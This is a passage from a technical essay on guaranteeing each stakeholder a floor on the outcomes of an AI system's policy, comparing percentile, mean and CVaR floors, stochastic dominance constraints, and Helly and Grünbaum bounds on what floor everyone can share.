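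Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, applies independence to payments instead of probabilities. Blending two gambles this way means averaging their worst outcomes, their median outcomes, and so on through the ranks. Someone who prefers X to Y must also prefer a blend of X and Z to the same blend of Y and Z. EconPort's *The Dual Theory* lists the other four axioms: only the distribution of outcomes matters, the person can rank all gambles consistently, small changes do not reverse a strict preference, and a gamble that is at least as good at every level is at least as good overall. A person who satisfies all five axioms values payments linearly and expresses any caution through the weights on the ranked outcomes. The theory avoids some anomalies of expected utility but, as EconPort notes, has the reverse anomalies.

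A percentile fails Yaari's continuity axiom because it puts all its weight on a single rank. In *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories*, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012) measure the distance between two gambles by the area between their quantile curves. They prove that continuity under this distance rules out positive weight on any single rank. The mean and CVaR are continuous in this sense.

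A small change to the reference distribution can shift a percentile sharply if the distribution has gaps. Suppose it is a list of 101 existing models, of which 51 give Dov a return of 0 and 50 give him 1. His median is 0. If the developer replaces one of the 51 with a model that gives him 1, his median jumps to 1, while his mean rises only from 0.495 to 0.505. The uniform distribution over the occupancy polytope has no such gaps.

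Nguyen uses a weaker continuity condition that does allow percentiles. Nguyen also requires that if returns are the sum of two parts, and both parts rank the reference policies in the same order, the floor for the total equals the sum of the floors for the parts. The remaining axioms are that the floor depends only on the distribution of returns, that raising every return can't lower the floor, and that adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to the floor. The axioms together allow only weighted averages of quantiles, so any other floor violates at least one of them.

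Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, uses a much more permissive definition of rationality. A person's choices need only fit some ordering of probability distributions over outcomes that never ranks a gamble below one it stochastically dominates. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given outcome level. By this standard, maximizing the median is as legitimate as maximizing expected utility.

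Manski also points out that the quantile rule can leave someone indifferent between two gambles even when one is better at nearly every rank. A median floor has the same weakness, since the best 49% of reference policies could all become twice as good for Dov without raising his floor. For choices between gambles, Manski breaks ties by comparing a second rank, then a third.

*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) provides axioms for this kind of chooser. The main one requires every gamble to have a pivotal event. Changing the outcomes outside that event does not affect the gamble's value, as long as those below the pivotal outcome stay at or below it and those above stay at or above it. The other four axioms cover consistent ordering, comparisons of likelihood, continuity and the existence of at least one strict preference. Together, the five axioms determine a unique rank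 τ. At τ = 0 the person judges a gamble by its worst outcome, and at τ = 1 by its best.

Rostek notes that a quantile maximizer's certainty equivalent is always one of the gamble's outcomes, which need not be true under expected utility. So a percentile floor is a return that some reference policy gives, even when only a compromise between reference policies would work for everyone.

### Which floors everyone can have at once

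The average of the reference policies in the occupancy polytope, x̄, is itself a policy. Stakeholder i's return from x̄ is the average of i's returns from the reference policies, so this single policy gives every stakeholder exactly their mean return.

It follows that everyone can also have any floor whose weights never rise with rank. Such weights start at 1 or above and end at 1 or below, because they average 1. Let r be a rank where they cross 1. Below r, w(u) − 1 is positive or zero while F_i^{-1}(u) − F_i^{-1}(r) is negative or zero, and above r the signs are reversed. Their product is never positive, so

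∫₀¹ (w(u) − 1) · (F_i^{-1}(u) − F_i^{-1}(r)) du ≤ 0.

The terms with F_i^{-1}(r) cancel because w(u) − 1 averages to zero. The weighted average of the quantiles is therefore no higher than the mean, so x̄ meets the floor. The argument holds for every worst-tail CVaR, any number of stakeholders and any reference distribution over policies.

Percentile floors have no such general assurance. Suppose Dov dislikes only A, Gwen dislikes only B and Jonas dislikes only C. Their returns are one minus the probability of the action each dislikes, so the three returns always add up to 2. All three people have the same floors as Dov in the table:

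- Mean: three returns of 0.667 add up to exactly 2, so the system can meet the floors, but only by choosing each action a third of the time.
- Median: three returns of 0.707 add up to 2.12, which no policy can provide.
- Average of the worst half: three returns of 0.471 add up to 1.41, which leaves room to spare.

Ana, Ben and Cleo each want a single action, and one policy can meet a median floor for all three. Each needs their action to have a probability of only 0.293, and the three probabilities add up to 0.88, which is less than 1. Median floors are more likely to conflict when people have long tails of bad policies that pull their means below their medians.

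When the reference distribution is uniform over the polytope, Grünbaum's inequality, a result about slicing convex bodies, guarantees that some policy meets a percentile floor of 1/e (about 36.8%) for everyone. This can fail with other reference distributions. Suppose the only reference policies are "always A", "always B" and "always C", each with a probability of one third. Dov's return is 0 under A and 1 under B or C. Any percentile floor above 33.3% would require the system to avoid A completely for Dov, B for Gwen and C for Jonas, and no policy can avoid all three. The mean floor is 0.667, which an even split between the three options meets.

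Dentcheva and Ruszczyński show that a weighted average never exceeds the mean, whatever the distribution, if and only if the lowest share p of ranks has at least a share p of the weight, for every p. Weights that never rise with rank meet this condition, but so do some that rise in places, such as a weight of 2 on the lowest quarter of ranks, 0 on the next quarter and 1 on the upper half.

An extension of the three-person example shows that we cannot relax this condition and still guarantee everyone their floor. Suppose there are n people and n actions. Each person dislikes k actions, and k people dislike each action. If the reference policies are the n pure actions, everyone's mean is 1 − k/n, and no policy can give them all more. But if the lowest k/n of the ranks has less than k/n of the weight, everyone's floor is above 1 − k/n. The mean is therefore the highest floor in the family that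 can always be met for everyone.

The floor may still be low. Under the uniform reference, x̄ doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so a developer could meet every mean and CVaR floor without finding out what people want. In the task with 20 steps that must all succeed, the mean floor is a success rate of 4.8%, and the worst-half average is 1.5%. A better reference distribution would help the people who depend on that system far more than a different set of weights would.

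### Why a cautious measure makes a weaker promise

CVaR is popular in finance as a cautious measure, and it has four properties that mathematicians together call "coherence". Raising every return can't lower it. Adding a constant to every return adds the same constant to CVaR, and doubling every return doubles it. The CVaR of a total is also at least the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. This holds because the policies that do worst on the total aren't necessarily the worst on each part, so each part's average over those policies is at least its own worst-tail average.

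Percentiles lack the last property. Suppose there are three equally likely reference policies, and Dov's return is the sum of a score for speed and a score for accuracy. The speed scores are 0, 1 and 1, and the accuracy scores are 1, 0 and 1, so each has a median of 1. The totals are 1, 1 and 2, so their median is also 1. A developer who set separate median floors for speed and accuracy would have to give Dov a total of at least 2, twice the median floor on his overall return. Rostek recounts the similar and well-known criticism that value at risk, a quantile of financial losses, doesn't reward diversification.

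When CVaR sets the floor, however, its caution works against the stakeholder. A person who fears a bad draw from the reference distribution will accept a lower certain return to avoid it, so their guaranteed minimum is lower. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński prove that, in Yaari's theory, people are risk-averse exactly when their weights never rise with rank. These are the same weights that produce floors at or below the mean. When CVaR measures the random outcomes of a single policy, caution instead makes the policy harder to approve.

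We can also think of a CVaR floor as a mean floor under a reference distribution that the developer has tilted in its own favor. At α = 50%, the developer may double the weight of any reference policy. It gets the lowest floor by doubling the weight of the policies a person likes least and dropping the others. A smaller α allows more tilting, so a stakeholder should ask for a good reason before accepting one.

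One good reason to use worst-half floors instead of mean floors is that they leave room for differences in how much people have at stake. With mean floors, the system must split its time evenly among the three actions for Dov, Gwen and Jonas. With worst-half floors, it can avoid A and split its time evenly between B and C. This gives Dov everything he wants and leaves Gwen and Jonas at 0.5 each, just above their floors. If A would seriously harm Dov while Gwen and Jonas have only mild dislikes, this is probably the better outcome.

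### Changing the scale

For every floor in the family, as for a percentile, changing the units does not change which policies meet the floor. Replacing R_i with aR_i + b, where a is positive, changes every quantile, and therefore the floor, in the same way as it changes each policy's return.

Manski also proves that a quantile maximizer's ranking of gambles stays the same under any strictly increasing function of the person's utilities, even one that stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Squaring all of Dov's returns leaves his ranking of policies unchanged, and his median floor still requires an original return of 0.707. But the mean of his squared returns is 0.5, so a mean floor on the new scale requires an original return of 0.707, up from 0.667. No policy can give Dov, Gwen and Jonas that much at once. Rostek cites a result by Chambers that quantiles are essentially the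 only rules that have this invariance and respect weak stochastic dominance.

The advantage is limited here because returns are linear on the occupancy polytope. Two linear functions that rank all policies in the same order can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, so an analyst who knows someone's full ranking of policies knows enough to calculate a mean or CVaR floor. The extra invariance is useful when scores aren't expected rewards, as with star ratings, letter grades or the output of a reward model that is reliable only about which answer is better.

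The full version of rank-dependent utility allows people to have curved utility functions, but these generally make the floor depend on the units. Suppose we judge Dov's reference gamble by the average square root of his return. The average is 0.8, which corresponds to a certain return of 0.64. Adding 1 to all his rewards doesn't change his preferences, but the average square root then corresponds to a certain return of 1.658. Subtracting the 1 gives a floor of 0.658, up from 0.64.

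Multiplying returns by a constant doesn't affect the result with power utility functions such as the square root, but adding a constant does. Exponential functions have the opposite problem. The developer could normalize returns to between 0 and 1 before applying the utility function, but the floor would then depend on each person's best and worst policies. If the utility function is risk-averse and the weights never rise with rank, the floor is still at or below the mean and x̄ still meets it.

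### Extreme policies and estimation error

*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) notes that expected utility may not exist when utilities are unbounded and fat-tailed, but quantiles always exist. Returns in a finite Markov decision process are bounded, so all of these floors exist, but a few extreme policies can still dominate an average.

If the worst 1% of the reference policies are worth −100 to Dov, his mean floor drops from 0.667 to −0.33, which any policy outside that 1% would meet. His CVaR floor, the average over the worst half, drops to −1.53, while his median stays at 0.707. A developer could make mean and CVaR floors almost useless by adding a few terrible policies to the reference distribution, without changing the median.

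At the other end of the distribution, a median floor can leave people with too little. If the best 1% of the policies were worth 100 to Dov, his mean floor would rise to 1.66, and x̄ would still meet it. His median floor would not change, even though the system could now do much more for him.

Extremes also make averages harder to estimate. In Dov's original example, estimates from 1,000 random policies have a standard error of about 0.011 for both the median and the worst-half average, and 0.007 for the mean. But if 1% of the policies are disasters, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing them all, and his estimated mean floor would then be near 0.67 instead of −0.33. CVaR at a low level has a further problem, because averaging the worst 1% of a sample of 1,000 uses only ten policies.

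When the average policy x̄ is known, a new stakeholder's mean floor is their return from x̄, so the developer doesn't need to sample separately for each person. For a percentile floor, the developer has to estimate the new person's return distribution. Jain and colleagues note that random sampling can approximate quantile shares, unlike some other fairness standards in their field.

Means are also easier to combine than quantiles. *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes that quantiles lack additivity and the law of iterated expectations. A developer can compute the overall mean return from the means of several regions, weighting each by its region's share of the reference policies, but can't compute the overall median from the regional medians.

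Errors in the inferred rewards affect all these floors to a similar degree. If every reward is within 0.01 of its true value, so is every return and every weighted average of the quantiles. But the percentile of a given policy may be much less certain. If an error raised each person's return by 0.01, Hana, who cares equally about 300 states, would move from the 50th percentile to the 73rd, while Ivo, who cares about one state, would move only to the 51st. It is safer to set Hana's floor as a return and check whether the policy reaches it, with a margin for error, than to report her exact percentile.

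### When to use which

A percentile floor makes sense when only the ranking of scores can be trusted, or when the reference distribution includes policies so bad that nobody should get credit for beating them. The developer needs to check that a single policy can meet every stakeholder's floor, and should consider Rostek's warning against using quantiles when the spread of outcomes matters.

The mean is probably the best floor when the rewards are reliable and the reference consists of serious candidates, such as each person's best policy or a list of working models. It accounts for how much better or worse each candidate is for a person, and some policy always meets it for everyone. CVaR is more useful as a fallback when mean floors would leave the system almost no choice, preferably at a level high enough to still rule out many poor policies.

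Jain and colleagues give another argument for quantiles in the division of indivisible goods. Quantile shares are "self-maximizing", which means that someone who lies about their preferences can't improve the worst outcome that would satisfy their claim. The proportional share lacks this property in that setting, but the mean floor has it in the occupancy polytope. Whatever preferences someone reports, x̄ meets the resulting floor, so a false report can't guarantee them a true return above their real mean.

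A stakeholder may also be a group whose members share a reward function but disagree about which rank should set their floor. Suppose one member of a hospital board judges a reference distribution by its 20th percentile and another by its 60th. If the board compromises on the 40th, it can prefer one distribution to another even though both members are indifferent, because two distributions can have the same 20th and 60th percentiles but different 40ths. Nguyen proves that a weighted average of percentiles respects unanimous judgments about every pair of distributions only if it puts all its weight on ranks that members use, here the 20th and 60th.

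Setting a floor only requires comparing the distribution with a guaranteed return. Nguyen shows that if the board must follow its members only when they all accept or all reject a guaranteed return in place of the distribution, it can put weight on any ranks from the lowest member's to the highest member's. With members' ranks running from the 20th to the 60th percentile, the 40th percentile is a legitimate compromise, but the mean isn't, because it also gives weight to ranks outside that range.

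## Guarantees on the whole spread of a person's possible outcomes

Every floor so far has applied to a return, which is an average over all the possible outcomes of a policy. But a person experiences only one of those outcomes, so a policy with a good average for them can still often turn out badly. For example, a single draw between A and B leaves Ana with everything or nothing.

To limit that risk, a developer can set conditions on the lottery of outcomes that a policy gives each person. Let X be the outcome one person gets from a single run, measured in that person's own rewards. Let Y be a benchmark lottery, such as the outcomes they would get from the system already in use. Four conditions are common:

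- A chance constraint names a threshold v and a tolerable failure rate δ, and requires Pr[X < v] ≤ δ.
- A CVaR floor requires the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes to be at least c. This is the measure from the previous section, applied to the outcomes of one policy instead of a set of reference policies.
- First-order stochastic dominance over Y requires Pr[X < v] ≤ Pr[Y < v] for every v. Wherever the person sets the bar, the policy is at least as likely as the benchmark to clear it.
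- Second-order stochastic dominance over Y requires E[max(η − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(η − Y, 0)] for every η. Each side is an average shortfall, the amount by which the outcome misses a target η, counted as zero when it reaches the target.

X first-order dominates Y exactly when everyone who prefers more to less would value X at least as highly as Y, and second-order dominates Y exactly when everyone who is also risk-averse would. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2012) explains the second equivalence. Adding up penalties for missing various targets can approximate any risk-averse utility function, so a policy with a smaller average shortfall at every target is better under every such function. A developer who uses dominance therefore doesn't need to find out how cautious Ana is.

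For a given benchmark, first-order dominance is the strongest condition. It implies second-order dominance, because if a person is no more likely to fall below any level, their average shortfall below each level is no larger. Second-order dominance is equivalent to having a CVaR at least as high as the benchmark's at every level α, so it implies any single CVaR floor that the benchmark meets. A CVaR floor of c at level α implies a chance constraint, namely that the person gets at least c with probability at least 1 − α. If outcomes below c had a probability above α, the worst fraction α of outcomes would all lie below c, and so would their average.

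None of these implications works in reverse. A chance constraint doesn't limit the size of failures, so requiring an outcome of at least 1 in 95% of runs allows either 0.9 or −1,000 in the remaining 5%. A certain outcome of 1 has second-order dominance over a fair coin toss between 0 and 2, but not first-order dominance, because the coin toss offers a 50% chance of 2.

The benchmark matters as much as the type of dominance. If the benchmark is a sure amount b, both types require the policy to deliver at least b every time. If outcomes are never negative and the benchmark gives 0 with probability δ and v otherwise, first-order dominance is equivalent to the chance constraint.

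Dominance can also fail to rank two lotteries. Suppose policy P gives Ana 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise, while policy Q gives her 1 for sure. P has the higher mean and Q has the better worst case, so neither dominates the other in either sense. *Beyond Expectations*, a paper on making dominance practical for machine learning, gives this as one reason the field has rarely used dominance. Dominance can't serve as a general objective to maximize, but it can be a constraint.

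### Tossing a coin between two policies

When no single course of action suits everyone, a system can choose at random between a policy that favors Ana and one that favors Ben. Even if both policies meet Ana's CVaR floor, the random choice between them might not meet it.

P and Q both meet a floor of 1 on the average of the worst half of her outcomes, but a fair coin toss between them does not. P's worst half consists of a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 1/4 chance of 2, so its average is 1. Q always gives her 1, so its average is also 1. The coin toss gives her 0 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 3/8. Its worst half consists of a 1/8 chance of 0 and a 3/8 chance of 1, so its average is 0.75.

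| | Ana's outcomes | Chance of at least 1 | Average of worst half | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 (25%), 2 (75%) | 75% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Q | 1 (100%) | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between P and Q | 0 (12.5%), 1 (50%), 2 (37.5%) | 87.5% | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Half of each | 0.5 (25%), 1.5 (75%) | 75% | 1 | 1.25 |

The drop occurs because half of P's worst half consists of 2s. In the coin toss, Q's outcomes of 1 rank below those 2s and replace them in the worst half. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, shows how to do this calculation in general. Here, the worst half of the coin toss contains the worst quarter of P, which averages 0, and the worst three quarters of Q, which average 1. Weighting these averages by 1/4 and 3/4 gives 0.75. Tselishchev proves that the CVaR of a random mixture of gambles is never above the average of their separate CVaRs, and that the same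 is true of the wider family of cautious rank-weighted averages.

In the last row of the table, the system instead divides its time or budget so that Ana gets half of P's outcome plus half of Q's. Her CVaR is then at least the average of its values under P and Q. *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020) notes that a similar contrast, between tossing a coin and averaging gambles rank by rank, separates expected utility from Yaari's theory.

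It is debatable whether Ana should mind the 0.75, because she gets a policy that meets her floor however the coin lands. If she cares about her position after the toss, a developer could reasonably apply the floor to each policy the system might adopt instead of to the coin toss. But the lower figure matters if she has to make plans before the toss.

Chance constraints avoid the problem. If a coin toss decides between two options, the probability of falling below v is the average of their two probabilities, so if neither exceeds δ, the average doesn't either. But dividing resources between two options that each meet the constraint can violate it. Suppose two projects each return 2 with probability 90% and nothing otherwise, independently. Each meets the constraint "at least 2 with probability 90%", and so does a coin toss between them. Putting half the budget into each returns 2 only if both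 succeed, which happens 81% of the time.

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) shows that if two gambles have the same quantile, so does any random mixture of them, and that only four kinds of rank-based measure have this property. *Risk Measures with the CxLS property* (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014) finds that the convex risk measures that have it are generalized versions of "shortfall risk", which limits an expected loss. This suggests that a developer who cares about the size of failures could cap the average shortfall below one fixed target instead of using CVaR. With a target of 1, the average shortfall is 0.25 under P, 0 under Q and 0.125 under the coin toss. The coin toss's shortfall is the average of the other two, so it meets any cap that both policies meet.

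For both kinds of dominance, a random mixture of two policies that satisfy all the conditions also satisfies them, because each condition is linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. This is true of Pr[X < v] ≤ Pr[Y < v] for each fixed v, and of the shortfall condition for each fixed η.

The example is consistent with the equivalence between second-order dominance and a CVaR floor at every level, because any benchmark that both P and Q dominate must be worse than either of them. The best such benchmark gives 0 with probability 1/4 and 4/3 otherwise. Its worst-half average is 0.67, below the coin toss's 0.75. A developer who sets a single CVaR floor instead can set it as high as 1 for these two policies.

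### Lotteries over places in a ranking

First-order dominance also works when outcomes are ranked but have no numerical values. Suppose two people must choose one of five options, and each person ranks the options from first place to fifth. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021), in *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining*, ask what lottery over places a procedure can guarantee each person, whatever the others do. A guarantee is feasible if, for every combination of rankings, some lottery over the options gives each person a distribution of places that equals or dominates the guaranteed one.

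The two people could each strike two of the five options. At least one option remains, and anyone who strikes their two lowest-ranked options is sure to get their third choice or better. They could instead use random dictatorship, where a coin toss decides who chooses. Each person then gets their first choice with probability at least 1/2, but may get their last choice otherwise. Or they could draw an option at random, which gives each person a 1/5 chance of each place in their ranking.

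| Guaranteed chance of | Each strikes two | Random dictator | Uniform lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth place or better | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Third place or better | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| Second place or better | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| First place | 0% | 50% | 20% |

No guarantee dominates another, because none is at least as high as another in every row. Strikes give the highest guarantee in the top two rows and the lowest in the bottom two. Random dictatorship gives a higher guarantee than the uniform lottery in the bottom two rows but a lower one in the top two.

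Which guarantee is best for someone depends on how much they value each place in their ranking. If the steps between places are all worth the same, the three guarantees are equally good, because each gives third place on average. If each step up is worth less than the one before, vetoes are best, followed by the uniform lottery and then random dictatorship, by second-order dominance. Someone who cares only about getting their first choice would reverse that order. Bogomolnaia and colleagues suggest vetoes for choosing an expensive infrastructure project or filling a position for life, and random dictatorship for dividing time between activities.

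They also describe all the best guarantees for two people, those that no other feasible guarantee dominates. These are exactly the lotteries symmetric around the middle place, with equal chances of first and last, of second and second-last, and so on. To see why, suppose the two people rank the options in opposite orders. One person's first place is then the other's last, so no procedure can guarantee both of them a higher chance of first place than of last. The same applies to the top two places and the bottom two. If a guarantee gives the bottom places more probability than the top ones, another feasible guarantee can shift some of it upward.

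With five options, every best guarantee for two people is a mixture of three procedures. In the first, each person strikes two options. The second is random dictatorship. In the third, each person strikes one option and a coin toss decides who chooses from the rest, which guarantees each person an even chance of their second or fourth choice. The uniform lottery is a mixture of the three with weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, respectively.

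If there are at least as many people as options, the uniform lottery is the single best guarantee, at least as good as every other feasible one. Suppose three people rank A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Giving each of them more than a one-third chance of their first choice would require probabilities that add up to more than 1. Giving each more than a two-thirds chance of one of their top two is impossible for the same reason. For a system with a million users and a thousand possible actions, a developer who knows nothing about the users' preferences can't guarantee everyone anything better than an action chosen uniformly at random. In a system with one state, choosing this way is the average policy x̄ from the previous section.

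This is a worst case over all possible preferences, and real preferences usually allow a stronger guarantee. Instead of running the lottery outright, the developer can have the system propose an outcome using any other procedure, then let each person reject it and force a uniform draw. Everyone keeps the guarantee, and they may all prefer the proposal to the draw.

With three people and six options, choosing at random between two procedures can give a weaker guarantee than another available procedure. In the first procedure, each person strikes one option and the outcome is drawn at random from the other three. This guarantees each person a 1/3 chance each of their third, fourth and fifth choices. The second is a version of random dictatorship. The simple version leaves each person with up to a 2/3 chance of their last choice, since the other two people might both name it. A better version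 draws from three options, adding another whenever two people name the same one, and guarantees a 1/3 chance each of the first, fifth and sixth choices. Tossing a coin between the two procedures is still feasible, but a uniform lottery over all six options gives a guarantee that dominates the coin toss's.

The published version of the paper, *On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, shows that with three or more people and at most twice as many options as people, mixing the uniform lottery with one of these two procedures yields nearly all the best guarantees. The full set of best guarantees is unknown when there are more options. The paper also notes that Condorcet-type and Borda-type voting rules do badly by this standard, because with three or more people, a person gets their last choice if everyone else reports the opposite ranking.

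### Optimizing and learning under dominance constraints

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński introduced optimization under dominance constraints in 2003. A decision-maker maximizes an objective, such as expected profit, while requiring the random outcome to be at least as good as a benchmark under second-order stochastic dominance. As Haskell and Jain recount, the constraint acts like adding a risk-averse utility function of the outcome to the objective. The decision-maker supplies only the benchmark, and solving the problem yields the utility function. In 2004, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński extended the approach to first-order dominance.

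Haskell and Jain bring these constraints into Markov decision processes. They apply second-order dominance to the rewards at individual steps of a long run. The average shortfall below a target η is then

Σ d(s, a) · max(η − R(s, a), 0),

where d(s, a) is again the share of steps on which the system is in state s and takes action a. This is linear in d, so the problem is a linear program over the occupancy polytope. If the benchmark has only m possible values, it is enough to check the shortfall at those m targets, which adds only m constraints for each person.

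The guarantee limits how often steps go badly, but not how often whole runs do. Suppose one system tosses a fair coin at each of 100 steps to decide whether Ana gets A, and another tosses it once and gives her A at every step or at none. On average, she gets A at half the steps under either system, so both satisfy the same constraints on step rewards. The first gives her A between 40 and 60 times in about 96% of runs, while the second gives her A zero times in half of runs.

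One way to constrain Ana's total reward is to record in the state how much she has collected so far. The distribution of her final total is then linear in the new frequencies, but the state space becomes much larger. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) also extends the state, to handle a chance constraint that covers an entire run. Covering the entire run matters because a system that stays safe with probability 99% at each of 100 independent steps stays safe throughout only 37% of the time. The extension turns the problem into a Markov decision process with an ordinary additive constraint, and the paper proves that its algorithm converges to an optimal policy that satisfies the constraint.

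Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply first-order dominance to language models. An existing method, Safe RLHF, trains a model to be helpful while capping its average cost, a measure of harm that a separate model estimates for each response. Chittepu and colleagues instead want the whole distribution of costs to improve on that of a reference model. They compare the two distributions quantile by quantile and add up the gaps wherever the new model's cost is lower:

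∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ.

Here Q_ref(u) and Q_new(u) are the costs at rank u, and κ is the required improvement. The formula ignores quantiles at which the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model's cost is always 0, while the new model's is −20 nine times out of ten and 300 otherwise. The left side equals 18, which meets the requirement of κ = 10 used in their experiments, but the average cost has risen by 12. They acknowledge that the guarantee holds in full only if no such quantiles remain, and say that this typically happens, at least approximately, as training converges.

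In tests on a model with three billion parameters, weighting all quantiles equally produced responses that were safe 92% of the time according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. Most versions that put more weight on the highest costs did better. One with CVaR weights reached 97%, though its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, an independent judge preferred the CVaR version's response 29% of the time and Safe RLHF's 25% of the time, with the rest ties. Putting more weight on the worst responses seems to have helped more than dominance itself. The method also pools responses to all prompts, so even perfect dominance would not guarantee anything to a particular group of users.

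Other researchers use dominance when learning from demonstrations. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) train a system to dominate the demonstrators' results under a range of possible reward functions, so that it can support very different styles of behavior. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu infer rewards from an expert's behavior by minimizing violations of first-order dominance.

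Making people's outcome distributions similar is a different goal from guaranteeing each person a minimum. Chen and Marrero's *Fair Distributional Reinforcement Learning* penalizes a blood pressure treatment policy when healthier and more vulnerable patients have different outcome distributions. At the strongest penalty reported, the most vulnerable group's average rises from 5.11 to 6.19 quality-adjusted life years over a decade, while the healthiest group's falls from 9.74 to 8.01. By the paper's measure of inequality, existing clinical guidelines are even fairer, but they average only 5.41 for the healthiest group and 3.83 for the most vulnerable. Every group would be better off on average under any of the learned policies than under the guidelines.

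*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) gives each person a floor. Its method starts from an existing policy and looks for one that dominates it in every user's ranking of outputs. The method needs only these rankings, and it shifts probability from one output to another when every user ranks the second at least as high.

They tested it on a simulated robot that two users wanted to reach a goal quickly, though only one of them cared about avoiding certain areas. Their method raised the two users' average rewards by 0.62 and 0.44 standard deviations. A competing method, self-play preference optimization, raised one user's reward by 1.80 but lowered the other's by 0.22. It also produced the larger gain when they averaged the two users' rewards, 1.77 compared with 1.09.

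To check dominance, they drew 100 outcomes from the new policy and 100 from the old, then counted how many they could pair so that the user preferred the new outcome in each pair. Under their method, they could pair 100% of the outcomes for one user and 98.8% for the other, compared with 100% and 41% under the competing method.

Requiring a new policy to dominate an existing one carries over the existing policy's inequality, as a floor on win rates does. If the system starts with "always A", Ana's favorite, no change can help Ben without hurting her.

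The rule of shifting probability only when everyone agrees can also rule out improvements that would satisfy the guarantee. Suppose two users rank four outputs, from worst to best, as W, Y, X, Z and W, Z, X, Y. The system currently produces W and X half the time each. Switching to an even mix of Y and Z would be better for both users, who would each get their second-worst and best outputs instead of their worst and second-best. But the rule doesn't allow the switch, because it requires moving probability away from X, and the first user prefers only Z to X while the second prefers only Y.

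## How high a floor everyone can be promised

A developer who announces a percentile floor before knowing who the stakeholders will be needs some assurance that a policy can meet it. The highest floor they can safely promise depends on what they can assume. If people may have any preferences at all, that floor shrinks toward zero as the number of people grows. But if returns are linear and the reference distribution is uniform over the occupancy polytope, a floor of 1/e, or about 37%, is always possible, regardless of how many people there are or how much they disagree.

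### Any preferences: 1/n

Suppose the reference distribution is a list of m equally likely policies, which n people rank however they like. A policy's percentile for a person is the fraction of the list that the person ranks at or below it. Each person strikes every policy whose percentile is below 1/n. All the policies a person strikes rank at or below the best one they strike, which has fewer than m/n policies at or below it, so each person strikes fewer than m/n. Together they strike fewer than m, so at least one policy remains that everyone ranks at percentile 1/n or higher.

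Babichenko and colleagues start from this argument in their work on dividing goods. The argument requires only that each person can rank the options, so it still works if someone cares about the worst outcome instead of the average, or judges a policy by what other people get from it.

Without further assumptions, n people cannot all be guaranteed a floor higher than 1/n. Suppose the list contains three policies, and each of three people considers a different one the worst. Whichever policy the system follows will be someone's worst option, which puts that person at the 33rd percentile. The same construction works for any n, with n policies and n people who each rank a different policy last.

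For two people, the highest floor that can be promised is 50%, even if returns are linear on a convex set. For example, if Ana wants only A and Dov wants anything but A, their percentiles always add up to 100%, so at least one of them is at 50% or below. For a million users, the argument excludes only the worst millionth of each person's ranking.

### Linear returns: 1/(d + 1)

When returns are linear, the policies a person accepts under a given floor are those on one side of a flat cut through the polytope, so they form a convex set. By Helly's theorem, if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all the sets share a point.

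If the floor is below 1/(d + 1), then by the counting argument any d + 1 people together reject less than the whole reference distribution, so they can agree on a policy. By Helly's theorem, there is then a policy that everyone accepts. A floor of exactly 1/(d + 1) is also possible, as the limit of floors just below it. For example, the triangle of lotteries over A, B and C has two dimensions, so any number of people can agree on a lottery at a floor of one third.

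This works for every reference distribution over policies, including a list of existing models, as long as the system may also follow mixtures of the listed policies. No higher bound holds for all reference distributions. For example, suppose the reference consists of "always A", "always B" and "always C" in equal shares, and Dov, Gwen and Jonas each dislike a different action. Then they can't all have a floor above 33.3%.

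But d is usually large, which makes the floor low. In the warehouse simulation, the polytope has 1,215 dimensions, so the guaranteed floor is less than 0.1%. The floor can be much higher if people care about only a few things. If every reward function is a weighted sum of k features, such as speed, accuracy and cost, then we can describe each policy by its k average feature values, and everyone's return is linear in those values. The floor is then 1/(k + 1), however many users or states there are. It is 25% with three features and 50% with a single feature that some people want more of and others less. In the single-feature case, the median policy achieves the floor.

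### Uniform over a convex set: at least 1/e

A much higher floor is possible when the reference distribution is uniform over a convex set, as it is for the occupancy polytope and for K*, the set of returns from mixtures of each person's best policy. By Grünbaum's inequality, the policy at the center of mass, x̄, is at percentile

(d/(d + 1))^d

or higher for every stakeholder. This equals 50% in one dimension, 44.4% in two, 38.6% in ten and 37.0% in a hundred. It keeps falling toward 1/e, about 36.8%, but never reaches it. Alamdari and colleagues use the inequality to prove that a 1/e-quantile fair policy always exists.

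To see where the formula comes from, suppose the polytope is a cone when laid out along one person's returns, with the worst policies at its tip and the best at its base. The cone's center of mass is d/(d + 1) of the way from tip to base. The policies with lower returns for that person than the center of mass form a smaller copy of the cone, scaled by d/(d + 1) in each of the d dimensions, so they fill (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume.

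No other convex shape leaves less volume on the left. To show this, cut the polytope at its center of mass and reshape each side without changing its volume:

- Replace the left side with a cone that has the cut as its base and its tip pointing left. The sides of a convex body bulge outward compared with those of a cone, so the cone has to reach further left to hold the same volume.
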